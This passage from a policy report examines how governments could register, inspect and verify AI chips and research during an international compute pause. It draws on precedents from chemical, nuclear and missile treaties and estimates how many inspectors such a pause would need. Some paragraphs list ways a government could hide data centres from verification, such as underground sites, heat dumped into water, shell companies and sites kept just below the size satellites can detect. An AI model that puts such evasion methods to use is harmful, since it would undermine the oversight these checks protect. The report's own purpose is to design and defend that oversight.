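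The draft by Scher and colleagues applies to any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents that sits in one place, works on tasks together, or has links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building. H100-equivalents measure speed, so a smaller number of newer chips would qualify too. Few individuals own that much hardware.

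Each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find these groups of chips, list them and gather them into sites declared to the technical body. It would have to submit an updated register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, except in an emergency. A broken chip would count as working until its owner destroyed it under supervision and received a certificate. Splitting a group of chips to get under the threshold would break the agreement.

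Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could secure and monitor them, but groups of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would usually have to move to a larger facility, where their owners could use them remotely. The purpose is to leave few enough sites to monitor continuously. During a deep pause, moving chips is less urgent than registering them, because inspectors can seal an idle chip in a university basement. Moving thousands of small groups in the first four months would also give owners many chances to lose chips in transit. Governments could reasonably compile the register first and move the chips later in the pause, once the receiving sites have room.

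An appendix to the draft contains a more detailed timetable, which starts with the largest groups of chips.

| Size of group (H100-equivalents) | Target for registering it | Time it would need to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

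The targets are almost the same as the times in the last column, except for the very largest groups. The timetable seems to reflect how quickly each group could become dangerous at least as much as how quickly officials could find it. The timetable is an estimate by Scher and colleagues, and no government has tested it.

It also assumes a great deal of preparation. Before the agreement takes effect, national authorities would be tracking groups of chips above 1,000 H100-equivalents and would have trained staff for the work. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. If all the AI compute outside the sixty or so largest sites were in sites of 20,000 H100-equivalents each, there would be 1,600 more sites. Companies could declare that many in a day, but it is unclear who would guard them all.

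The appendix is also hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline. It allows two years to register groups of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, but the agreement requires countries to list and move them within 120 days. Both periods could make sense if owners had 120 days to declare their chips and authorities had two years to find undeclared ones. Under the current wording, though, many governments would be in breach by the fifth month.

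The draft would also require each new AI chip to be tracked from fabrication through packaging and assembly to the data centre, and production to halt at any plant where this isn't possible. Countries would not have to register small numbers of loose chips, but they would have to make reasonable efforts to notice anyone collecting them.

### What export controls can already confirm

The United States restricts exports of its AI chips, so it has been trying for several years to find out where they go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes checks that the US export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, could have running in about a year.

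An official or auditor can confirm where chips are by visiting the site, which works well but costs too much to do routinely. An auditor can also direct a video tour remotely, which is cheaper, but the owner could stage it or fake the picture with AI. Software can estimate a chip's distance from trusted servers by timing its replies. Avellar suggests using this timing check widely and saving video tours and visits for chips that give suspicious results. The timing check reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and it presumably wouldn't work at all on a chip without power. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* adds that location checks would be more useful alongside a central chip registry.

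Before a sale, an exporter can also check the customer by searching company filings for hidden links to a banned buyer and asking whether the declared use fits the customer's business. A furniture seller, for example, has no obvious need for a thousand accelerators. The search for hidden owners can't show what happens to the chips after the sale.

The agency is short of money and has outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for it for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar does not expect that to close the gap. Avellar therefore wants exporters and independent auditors to do much of the work, but no system for accrediting auditors exists yet. Most new compute stays in the United States, and export checks apply only to chips that leave the country, so a domestic register would need its own law.

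### Late declarations under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and gave each member 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the relevant parts of its chemical industry. Governments had known of this duty since the treaty opened for signature in January 1993. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), 31 of 87 states, or 36 percent, met the deadline. By the end of 1997, 73 of 105 members had submitted declarations. Many of these were incomplete, and inspectors found errors in some.

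Almost 30 percent of the declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, and it took until the end of 2002 for 142 of 147 states to submit theirs. The OPCW thought the most common causes were missing national laws and poor preparation, and in 2000 it started a project to help governments with the paperwork. The United States was in breach for more than two years because, according to the Arms Control Association, it didn't issue the rules telling its chemical companies how to declare until December 1999. The delay caused the OPCW logistical problems and annoyed other members.

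These states had relatively little reason to delay, since most had no chemical weapons and many had little to declare. Governments and companies would be asked to reveal something more valuable for a compute register. But the number of chips declared matters more than the number of states declaring. If the United States, China and a dozen others declared on time, the register could cover most of the world's compute even while most governments were late. The American delay is the more worrying part of this precedent, because a late declaration from the country with the most chips would leave most of the world's chips off the register.

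Governments could avoid late declarations by passing the law and publishing the forms before a pause begins. They could also require a "nil declaration", a signed statement that a country has nothing to report. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has recommended these for facilities already declared to it, because without a form it can't be sure whether it may still inspect them. Late filing to the OPCW has never completely stopped. OPCW (2025) counted 76 annual declarations for 2023 by the March 2024 deadline and another 20 afterwards, and Tonga had still not submitted its initial declaration at the end of 2024.

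Even a declaration made on time may need correcting. By the end of 2002, 11 states had declared 61 factories that had once made chemical weapons. Ten of the 11 amended their declarations after inspectors visited, for example to add a building or change a production capacity.

### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything on it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Nuclear inspectors long concentrated on correctness. The IAEA acknowledges that when it began work in a country, it used to tacitly assume that the first declaration was complete. It began to check completeness routinely only after its board told it to do so for South Africa in 1991.

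North Korea's case shows how quickly inspectors can find evidence that a declaration is false. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. It declared its nuclear material on 4 May, and inspections began that month. The declaration included some plutonium that North Korea said it had extracted from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from that operation. If both had come from the same batch of fuel, their compositions should have matched. By July it was becoming clear that they did not, which suggested that there was more plutonium. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) could say only that the missing amount might be grams or kilograms.

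The IAEA then tried to inspect two sites it thought held nuclear waste. In September 1992 its officials briefly visited one, a building under military control, and later learned that it had a lower floor they had not seen. North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. The agency demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993, and North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April, 11 months after the declaration, the board found the country in breach. The agency had taken about two months to see that something was wrong, but still had no way to find out how much was missing.

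A hidden data centre leaves no such trace in a declared one. The closest equivalent is a mismatch in the records, such as cooling equipment for 5,000 chips at a site that declares 2,000. A compute agreement should also settle North Korea's other objection in advance by stating that information from a foreign intelligence service is a valid reason to ask for a visit.

South Africa was far more cooperative. It had built six nuclear weapons in secret and decided in February 1990 to dismantle them. It melted down the uranium from the weapons before its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and it submitted its declaration on 30 October. In November the IAEA appointed a senior team to check whether the declaration was complete. The team worked through thousands of the enrichment plant's operating records to see whether the uranium that went in matched what the country said had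 come out.

A year later, the team had found no evidence that anything was missing, but the figures for two enrichment plants didn't balance. South Africa announced in March 1993 that it once had nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) described the inspection results that September. By then the agency had made 22 trips and more than 150 inspections. It had concluded that the figures for the weapons-grade plant were reasonable, but had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the other plant, which made low-enriched fuel. Heinonen's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) notes that this work continued.

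| Declaration | Political decision | Legal mandate | First operation | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | January 1993, treaty opens for signature | April 1997 (51 months) | May 1997, 31 states declare on time (1 month) | 142 of 147 states by the end of 2002 (68 months) |
| North Korea | December 1985, joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | April 1992 (76 months) | May 1992, declaration and inspections (1 month) | Not reached; found in breach in April 1993 |
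| South Africa | February 1990, order to dismantle | September 1991 (nearly 19 months) | November 1991, first inspections (2 months) | Mostly by September 1993 (2 years) |

Inspectors took about two years to check roughly a dozen nuclear facilities in South Africa, with the government's cooperation. The United States has far more data centres than that, but the South African team had to reconstruct production going back to the 1970s, whereas most of the world's AI compute is only a few years old and its manufacturers still exist. Since the first difference would lengthen the work and the second would shorten it, two years is a rough but reasonable guess for checking a cooperative country.

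### What a random sample can show

Inspectors can test whether a register is correct without visiting every site. If a fraction *p* of the entries are false and inspectors check *n* entries at random, the chance that they find no false entry is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they need to check enough entries to bring this down to 5 percent.

If 1 percent of the entries are false, inspectors must check 299 random entries to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495. If 10 percent are false, 29 checks are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. The size of the register hardly matters once it is large. For a register of only 1,000 entries with ten false ones, the required sample falls slightly, to 258. This makes sampling attractive for a new inspectorate. The OPCW completed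 125 inspections in 1997, its first year, so a few hundred checks would be ambitious but not unreasonable.

This calculation holds only if inspectors recognise every false entry they check. If they notice only half, they need 598 visits instead of 299. The calculation also treats all entries alike, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably put its false figures in one or two large entries. If only one of 5,000 entries is false, a random sample of 299 has a 6 percent chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore visit all the largest sites and sample the smaller ones at random.

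Inspectors who sample only from a register cannot find a site that isn't in it, however large the sample. They could check all 5,000 entries, find every serial number in place, and learn nothing about an undeclared warehouse across the road with 50,000 more chips. To find the warehouse, they need a second list compiled by someone other than its owner.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Comparing two lists can also help estimate how many sites are missing from both. Suppose owners declare 4,000 sites. Officials separately compile 2,000 delivery addresses from server makers' records, and 1,900 of these are in the register. The other 100 are leads to follow up. Since 5 percent of the addresses on the second list are missing from the register, about 5 percent of all sites may be missing from it too. That would put the true total near 4,210, with about 110 sites on neither list.

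This estimate works only if hidden sites are as likely as other sites to appear in the delivery records, but people who hide chips try to keep their sites out of those records. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by late 2025. The sales records for those chips may look normal, so it may take a visit to the buyer to discover the problem.

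Officials therefore also need evidence that doesn't depend on paperwork. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the main kinds and how a determined government could evade them. Satellites can see the buildings and cooling units of a large data centre, and infrared cameras can detect its heat, but the owner could build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. Electricity use can reveal a site unless the site is inside a power plant. Customs data can show that a country is importing more chips than its declared sites could use, but not how many it makes itself. Banks can flag large hardware purchases, though a buyer can disguise these with shell companies.

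Hidden chips that are switched off during a pause give out no heat and use no power, so the most useful electricity records are those from the months before the shutdown. Governments should order utilities to keep them. Hidden chips that keep running would become easier to notice, because the large data centres around them would have shut down.

All these methods work better on large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Forty-four sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would hold 1 percent of the world's AI compute, so someone could hide a large stock by spreading it across sites slightly too small for satellites to find easily.

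Below that size, officials depend mostly on informants. Data centres need electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report a hidden site. The US securities regulator pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information, and Wasil and colleagues cite its scheme as a precedent. A similar reward for reporting hidden chips could be generous and still cost little compared with the chips. It would work less well in countries where informants fear prison, and outsiders would most want informants in those countries. The IAEA says it can't effectively check whether a state's declaration is complete unless the state cooperates closely.

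### What a register could cover at 3, 12 and 24 months

The time estimates below count from the day governments have the legal power to demand declarations. Estimates marked "sourced" come from a named work or the record of a precedent. Those marked "inferred" are judgements based on that evidence.

| Time | Sourced | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Scher and colleagues aim to register groups above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Under the chemical weapons treaty, 36 percent of states declared within 30 days. | Declarations from the five largest owners and most other big operators, covering perhaps 80 percent of the world's compute. Inspectors have checked few entries. |
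| 12 months | Avellar expects checks on the location of exported chips to be possible in about a year. The OPCW had declarations from 70 percent of its members after eight months. | Most groups above 100 H100-equivalents in cooperative countries. Officials have matched recent sales to owners and have a list of unexplained gaps. |
| 24 months | Scher and colleagues aim to register all groups above 16 H100-equivalents. The IAEA had largely confirmed South Africa's declaration after about two years. | A reasoned judgement on completeness for cooperative countries. No such judgement for a country that refuses access. |

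The 80 percent figure is the least certain. It starts from the 71 percent that the five companies hold and adds an estimate for other large cloud firms and for China. It would drop sharply if China declared late or if either government left out its military computers.

A one-year pause would therefore probably produce a good list of the large sites but leave many open questions about the small ones. That would be enough to confirm a cut of about 80 percent, but confirming a cut of 90 percent would require listing the smaller owners too. Governments could save several months by ordering chip makers, server companies and utilities now to keep their records, which would not commit anyone to a pause.

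## Inspectors on site

Inspectors have to visit the data centres to check whether the register is right. In the first round of visits, called the baseline inspection, they would compare each declaration with the chips on site and confirm that those chips were off. Governments have sometimes put inspectors into the field quickly, in one case four days after deciding to send them, but finding out whether the inspectors had seen everything has taken years.

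### What a visit involves

The most useful model for inspections between two rivals is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspection protocol, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, settled in advance most of what the two sides might have argued about when inspectors arrived at a site.

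The treaty gave inspectors a right to enter the listed sites. Each government had to name its inspectors, 200 at most, within a day of the treaty's entry into force. The other government had 20 days to object to any of them and 30 days to issue visas valid for at least two years. The IAEA had more trouble getting its inspectors accepted. Mullen's 1990 Los Alamos study of the agency's experience, *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention*, found that states often took longer than the 30 days allowed to accept an inspector. Some refused people because of their nationality, and others accepted only those who spoke a particular language. A compute agreement could avoid much of this by treating silence as consent. The domestic law that orders data centres to switch off could also require their owners to let inspectors in.

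An American team gave 16 hours' notice that it was flying to Moscow, but didn't say which site it wanted to see. It named the site between four and 48 hours after landing, and its Soviet escorts then had nine hours to take the team there. The team could have up to ten members, at least two of whom had to speak the host's language. It had 24 hours to inspect the site and four more to write its report.

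Inspectors who gave nine hours' warning could still catch an owner with too many chips, because nobody can empty a large data centre in that time, but they would arrive far too late to catch a forbidden computation, which an operator can stop in seconds. To check that a site had been idle, they would need its electricity records for the previous weeks, and preferably seals that they had put on the equipment during an earlier visit.

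The first INF teams carried tape measures, flashlights, scales and cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. Even these caused some suspicion. Escorts examined every item at the airport, and the two sides kept the equipment in a store that neither could open alone. Only the host could operate the cameras, and each side got a copy of every photograph. More complicated equipment took longer. The treaty let the Americans station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. They arrived on the first day of inspections, but the X-ray machine for checking what left the factory began operating almost 21 months later. A data centre inspector could start with a serial-number reader, an electricity meter, a thermal camera and tamper-evident seals, all already on the market.

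Both governments wanted to protect military secrets that the treaty didn't cover. Inspectors could look inside a building or container only if it was large enough to hold a banned item, and they had to keep what they learned confidential even after leaving the job. The equivalent rule for chips might let inspectors enter any room with enough power and cooling for a reportable number of accelerators, but not read any data stored there. Secrets should be easier to protect during a deep pause than afterwards, because inspectors can learn very little about an owner's work from a machine that is switched off. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the two superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Companies may still worry about spies posing as inspectors, but governments have accepted comparable risks before.

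If an inspector saw something suspicious, the escort had to explain it during the visit. If the explanation didn't resolve the concern, the host photographed the object and the question went into the report. Either government could then take the question to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that first met on 6 June 1988, more than three weeks before the first inspection. The commission could settle a question only if both sides agreed. Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) describes an American request to convene the commission, made when Washington was accusing Russia of testing a banned missile. The commission didn't resolve the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. A joint commission is therefore well suited to clearing up misunderstandings about diagrams and serial numbers, but it can't force a government that is deliberately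 cheating to admit it.

### How quickly governments have done it

A military task force started planning the American inspectorate a week before President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspection Agency and INF Treaty Chronology*, the new agency was founded on 26 January 1988 and its first 40 staff arrived on 8 February. By mid-March it had found 200 inspectors, including 20 team leaders.

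The agency's director, General Roland Lajoie, chose experienced officers whose judgement he trusted because there was no time to write a full training programme, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency* recounts. Most of the team leaders had at least 15 years of service and spoke Russian. Between April and June, teams held mock inspections at all 31 American missile sites covered by the treaty, speaking Russian and using the real site diagrams. Two of Lajoie's senior officers wanted to postpone the exercise because some team leaders weren't available, but he refused. The Federation of American Scientists' *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions* quotes one escort who thought the exercise was among the wisest things the agency did, because it let people make mistakes before the Soviets arrived.

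The treaty entered into force on 1 June and inspections began on 1 July. Over the next 60 days, American teams covered 129 Soviet sites in 114 inspections (133 according to the agency's chronology), and Soviet teams carried out 31. Together, the two sides counted 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. The baseline was complete less than nine months after the signing. Staff had worked 60 to 70 hours a week that spring, and an interpreter told the Federation of American Scientists' historians that teams were tired by the end.

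The United Nations moved faster in Iraq. On 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under the supervision of a new Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq was given 15 days to declare what it had. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that the terms of access took effect on 14 May and that the first chemical weapons inspection began on 9 June, 67 days after the resolution. The IAEA had started its nuclear inspections in May.

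UNSCOM's headquarters had no more than a dozen officers and experts during those months. Governments lent the commission most of its inspectors and paid their salaries, according to the *Compendium of Iraq’s Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. New inspectors trained in Bahrain for a few days to a week, and most served on only one or two missions.

In Syria, inspectors arrived even sooner after the decision. In September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove the country's chemical weapons. The OPCW and the Security Council adopted it on 27 September, and an advance team reached Damascus on 1 October, as UN News' *UN inspectors begin mission to disable Syria’s chemical production facilities* (2013) reported. By 27 October, inspectors had inspected 21 of the 23 declared sites, according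 to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW completes first round of verification activities in Syria* (2013). The other two were too dangerous to reach. At that point the mission had 26 OPCW experts and 50 UN staff.

The Chemical Weapons Convention itself took much longer, because it could enter into force only 180 days after the 65th state ratified it. Hungary was the 65th, in October 1996. In the meantime, a preparatory commission in The Hague wrote procedures, bought equipment and trained the first inspectors before they had the legal right to inspect. They made their first visits in June 1997, weeks after the treaty took effect. This avoided a mistake that Mullen had found at the IAEA, which left training mostly to occasional courses and experience on the job until the late 1970s.

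| Inspectorate | Political decision | Legal mandate | First operation | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 (6 months) | July 1988 (7 months) | August 1988, all listed sites (nearly 9 months) |
| UN commission in Iraq | April 1991 | April 1991 (same day) | June 1991 (2 months) | October 1994, long-term monitoring provisionally in operation (42 months) |
| Removal of Syria's chemical weapons | 14 September 2013 | 27 September 2013 (13 days) | October 2013 (17 days) | 21 of 23 declared sites in October 2013 (6 weeks); full programme never confirmed |
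| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 (51 months) | June 1997 (53 months) | Declarations from 142 of 147 states by the end of 2002 (nearly 10 years) |

Judging by these cases, recruitment and training do not cause the long delays in setting up an inspectorate. The INF agency carried out its first inspection five months after getting its first director. The chemical inspectorate spent most of its four preparatory years waiting for governments to ratify the treaty. A government that expects a compute pause could therefore start training inspectors before there is an agreement, and let them practise at its own data centres.

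### What the fast cases already had

All three fast inspectorates could draw on people who already knew the subject. The INF agency recruited officers who had commanded missile units or served as attachés in Moscow. The US Air Force flew them around after the agency found that leasing aircraft would cost more than $50 million a year. UNSCOM recruited from national defence laboratories and from advisers to the diplomats who were then negotiating the chemical weapons treaty. The OPCW had been carrying out inspections for 16 years when it went to Syria. Many people know how to run a data centre, but most work for the companies that inspectors would check.

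There were also few sites to inspect. The INF Treaty listed 130 on the Soviet side and 31 on the American side, and Syria declared 23. Inspectors in Syria could follow the chemical weapons treaty's rules, and the INF teams had a protocol that their governments had negotiated line by line. Nobody had run international inspections of chemical weapons or missiles before UNSCOM, so its first teams wrote the procedures as they went along. The INF's nine months also exclude the negotiations, which had started in 1981.

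Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and Syria faced the threat of American air strikes. This pressure got inspectors into both countries quickly and gave them sweeping powers. In Iraq they could go anywhere without notice, copy any document, interview officials and take samples out of the country. It was much less effective at making either government tell the truth.

Iraqi personnel fired warning shots in June 1991 to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September they held a team in a car park for four days. The following March, Iraq admitted that it had secretly destroyed more than 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 missiles that it had left out of its declarations. It had told the UN in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons programme, and it revealed the extent of its past programme only in 1995, after the official in charge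 of its military industries defected. Uncovering that major programme took four years, even though Iraq had been defeated in war and the inspectorate was the most intrusive ever created.

Syria's declaration looked better at first. American officials had counted at least 45 sites, and Syria listed only 23. But *Syria's CW declaration*, an article on the specialist chemical weapons blog The Trench, noted that the 23 sites contained 41 separate facilities, so the two counts might be compatible. Syria had also declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, roughly a third more than outsiders expected. The joint mission closed in September 2014 after overseeing the removal of the declared stockpile.

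The inspectors of 2013 did their job well, but they saw only what Syria chose to declare, and doubts about the declaration grew afterwards. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to resolve gaps in it. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly over the next decade but never satisfied the team that it was complete. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in the programme.

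A compute pause would have some of these advantages. If the United States and China both wanted it, inspections between them would resemble the INF case, in which each side had a reason to keep the other satisfied. Inspections in third countries that joined under pressure might be more like those in Iraq or Syria. There would probably be more sites to inspect than in any of the fast cases.

UNSCOM's second task is a better guide to what happens when the chips are turned back on. After dealing with the declared weapons, it had to monitor ordinary factories and laboratories that could be used to make new ones. Iraq refused to accept this until November 1993. The commission then needed a little over ten months to bring the system into provisional operation, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1994). It had planned individual monitoring arrangements for about 155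 sites but had not finished writing all of them. Its staff and the governments that supported it lacked some of the expertise, so it had to hire specialists from private industry. Data centres that can lawfully run at full load would pose a similar problem on a larger scale. If setting up monitoring for them took as long as it did in Iraq, the work would have to begin by the second month of a one-year pause.

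Borrowed inspectors also created a political problem. According to UNMOVIC's history, it was sometimes hard to show that inspectors on loan from governments answered only to UNSCOM, the earlier commission. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts, and inspections ended in 1998. UNMOVIC, its successor, hired nearly all its inspectors as UN staff, trained them before they went to Iraq, and accepted intelligence from governments without giving any back. A compute inspectorate could reasonably use borrowed staff for the baseline and replace them over the following year. The problem is smaller between the United States and China, because under a treaty like the INF both countries know that the inspectors work for the other side.

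### Who should do the inspecting

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals and students spent two days studying records of past treaties at an event held by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The records cover 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) sorts inspectors into three types: states that inspect each other, a new organisation created by the treaty, and an existing organisation to which the parties delegate the work.

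Bilateral treaties in the dataset use mutual inspection 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members use an organisation's inspectors in 47 percent of cases, about ten times as often as bilateral ones. Organisations also rely on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Only bilateral treaties protect national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence tools that a state controls itself. These treaties contain all ten clauses that forbid interference with such tools and all seven bans on concealment.

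The dataset records what negotiators wrote down, so it can't show which type of inspector catches more cheating. Some of the pattern is unsurprising, because two countries rarely need a new organisation to inspect each other. The dataset does suggest that a compute agreement with many members would be doing something new if it protected satellite surveillance, which would help find hidden data centres.

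Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with three layers of checking. The first would be a global monitoring network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, along with information that companies volunteer. The second would be inspectors, who would visit the most important sites routinely and other sites when the network detected an anomaly or a member state asked them to. The third would be a right to make challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. An unusual pattern in the computing data would trigger these automatically.

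Proponents want inspections to be triggered automatically because states are reluctant to accuse each other, especially when the suspect has a powerful friend. The chemical weapons treaty has let its members demand challenge inspections since 1997, but none has ever done so. Automatic triggers could solve this problem, but only if they don't go off too often. Suppose the network monitored 1,600 sites and gave a false alarm at 1 percent of them each week. Inspectors would have to make 16 needless urgent visits a week, and governments would soon start looking for ways to ignore the alarms.

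The order of the layers also doesn't fit a short pause. The test-ban organisation's sensor network, one of the models for this proposal, is still incomplete after 30 years, whereas all three fast inspectorates had people on site within seven months of the political decision. Electricity records might be available early, but inspectors would have to do most of the other checking during the pause. The network could take over more of it later. This order would also suit an agreement in which the United States and China inspect each other first and a wider organisation follows.

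### How many inspectors a pause would need

Suppose inspectors have to visit 500 sites in 60 days, the same period as under the INF Treaty. They work in teams of eight, and each team covers one site a week, including travel and writing the report. Sixty days is about 8.6 weeks, so the number of teams is:

500 ÷ (60 ÷ 7) = 58.3, rounded up to 59

Fifty-nine teams of eight make 472 inspectors. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

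| Change to the example | Teams | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 472 |
| Each team covers two sites a week | 30 | 240 |
| The baseline lasts 120 days | 30 | 240 |
| Teams work at the pace of the American INF inspectors | 78 | 624 |
| Inspectors visit only the 60 largest sites | 7 | 56 |
| They visit the 60 largest and a random 300 of the others | 42 | 336 |
| They visit 1,660 sites | 194 | 1,552 |

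One site a week is slightly optimistic compared with 1988, when 20 American teams averaged about 6.5 sites each in 60 days. Soviet missile bases were much further apart than most data centres, but the INF inspectors counted 7,681 items in total, fewer than the chips in many single AI data centres. Teams would therefore have to check a sample of serial numbers in each building instead of reading them all.

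The number of sites is the least certain assumption. The last row of the table adds the rough estimate of 1,600 smaller sites to the 60 largest, but the real number of smaller sites could be much higher. To test the register, inspectors would visit all the largest sites and a random sample of the rest, which would take fewer people than in the basic example.

Inspectors also need support. Mullen reports that around 1990 the IAEA had about 200 inspectors and 300 support staff. At that ratio, 472 inspectors would need about 700 support staff, for a total close to 1,200. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American planners in 1988 expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, although this included escorts for Soviet teams.

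Routine visits after the baseline would take fewer people. The IAEA's 200 inspectors spent about 10,000 person-days a year on site, or 50 days each, and covered some 500 nuclear facilities and 400 other locations. If four inspectors visited each of 500 data centres twice a year for two days each time, they would use 8,000 person-days, which would take 160 inspectors at the IAEA's rate. But they would need better technical skills than the baseline teams, because they would have to judge what running machines were doing.

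The two countries would need different numbers of inspectors. In 1988, the United States had to inspect four times as many sites as the Soviet Union did. With chips, China would need more inspectors because the United States has several times as much AI compute, and American companies would have to host most of the visits.

Recruiting experts could be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. In 1946, an American report on controlling atomic energy warned that inspectors would have a "motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Mullen found that the IAEA had nevertheless hired enough inspectors, partly because some governments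 topped up their salaries.

Baseline teams wouldn't need many AI researchers. Data centre technicians, electricians and interpreters could count chips and read meters. A pause would also leave many AI engineers with less to do, and some might accept a temporary post. Even at $500,000 each, 472 inspectors would cost $236 million a year, a small fraction of the value of the chips they would be checking. The bigger difficulty would be getting inspectors who hope to return to an AI company to report it.

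### Checking limits on research

A cut in compute still leaves people free to improve algorithms, so the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts some research as well as chips.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how to check compliance with such a rule. It cites an analysis of the advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is the number in one standard server and half the number at which the draft agreement starts to register chips. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every machine of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a deep cut in compute would still slow research by making discoveries hard to test at scale.

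People are easier to find than small machines. Scher puts the number of researchers who could push the frontier forward at thousands or tens of thousands. Of the 28 methods he lists, several depend mainly on talking to them or to those around them:

- Whistleblowers could report secret projects through anonymous channels, with rewards like those for reporting hidden chips and, if they need it, asylum for themselves and their families.
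- Officials could interview researchers about their work since the restrictions began. Someone from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty already have the right to interview staff.
- Five or more employees from different parts of a company could periodically sign a statement that it is doing no banned research, much as American chief executives have to certify their companies' accounts.
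- Full-time auditors could work inside the main AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Scher thinks governments could introduce whistleblower schemes, interviews and signed statements without much difficulty. Interviewing 10,000 researchers once a year would take only 50 officials, working in pairs that each held two interviews a day for 200 days a year. The interviews would be most useful if the officials compared the answers, since members of a secret project would all have to tell the same story.

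None of this would reliably expose a well-run government project. Employees can sign false statements, and Scher notes that lie detectors are not dependable. But a ban would make it harder for a secret project to recruit people and keep them quiet. Scher guesses informally that outlawing frontier research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

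The rules would need careful limits. Scher leaves open which research an agreement should ban, but interviewers can't ask useful questions until someone decides. A vague ban would frighten people away from harmless work and might stop some of the safety research the pause is meant to allow. Governments could also use the same interviews, searches and monitoring against political opponents. Whistleblower channels carry less of this risk than most other methods, which is another reason to set them up first.

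These methods will also become less useful as AI systems take over research from people. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. A project that used AI systems to do its research would need to recruit fewer people, so fewer people might report it. It would still need chips to run those systems, which is one reason Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in enforcing limits on research.

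## Devices that check what chips are doing

Once the chips are back on, machines in a data centre look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that both jobs consist of the same basic arithmetic.

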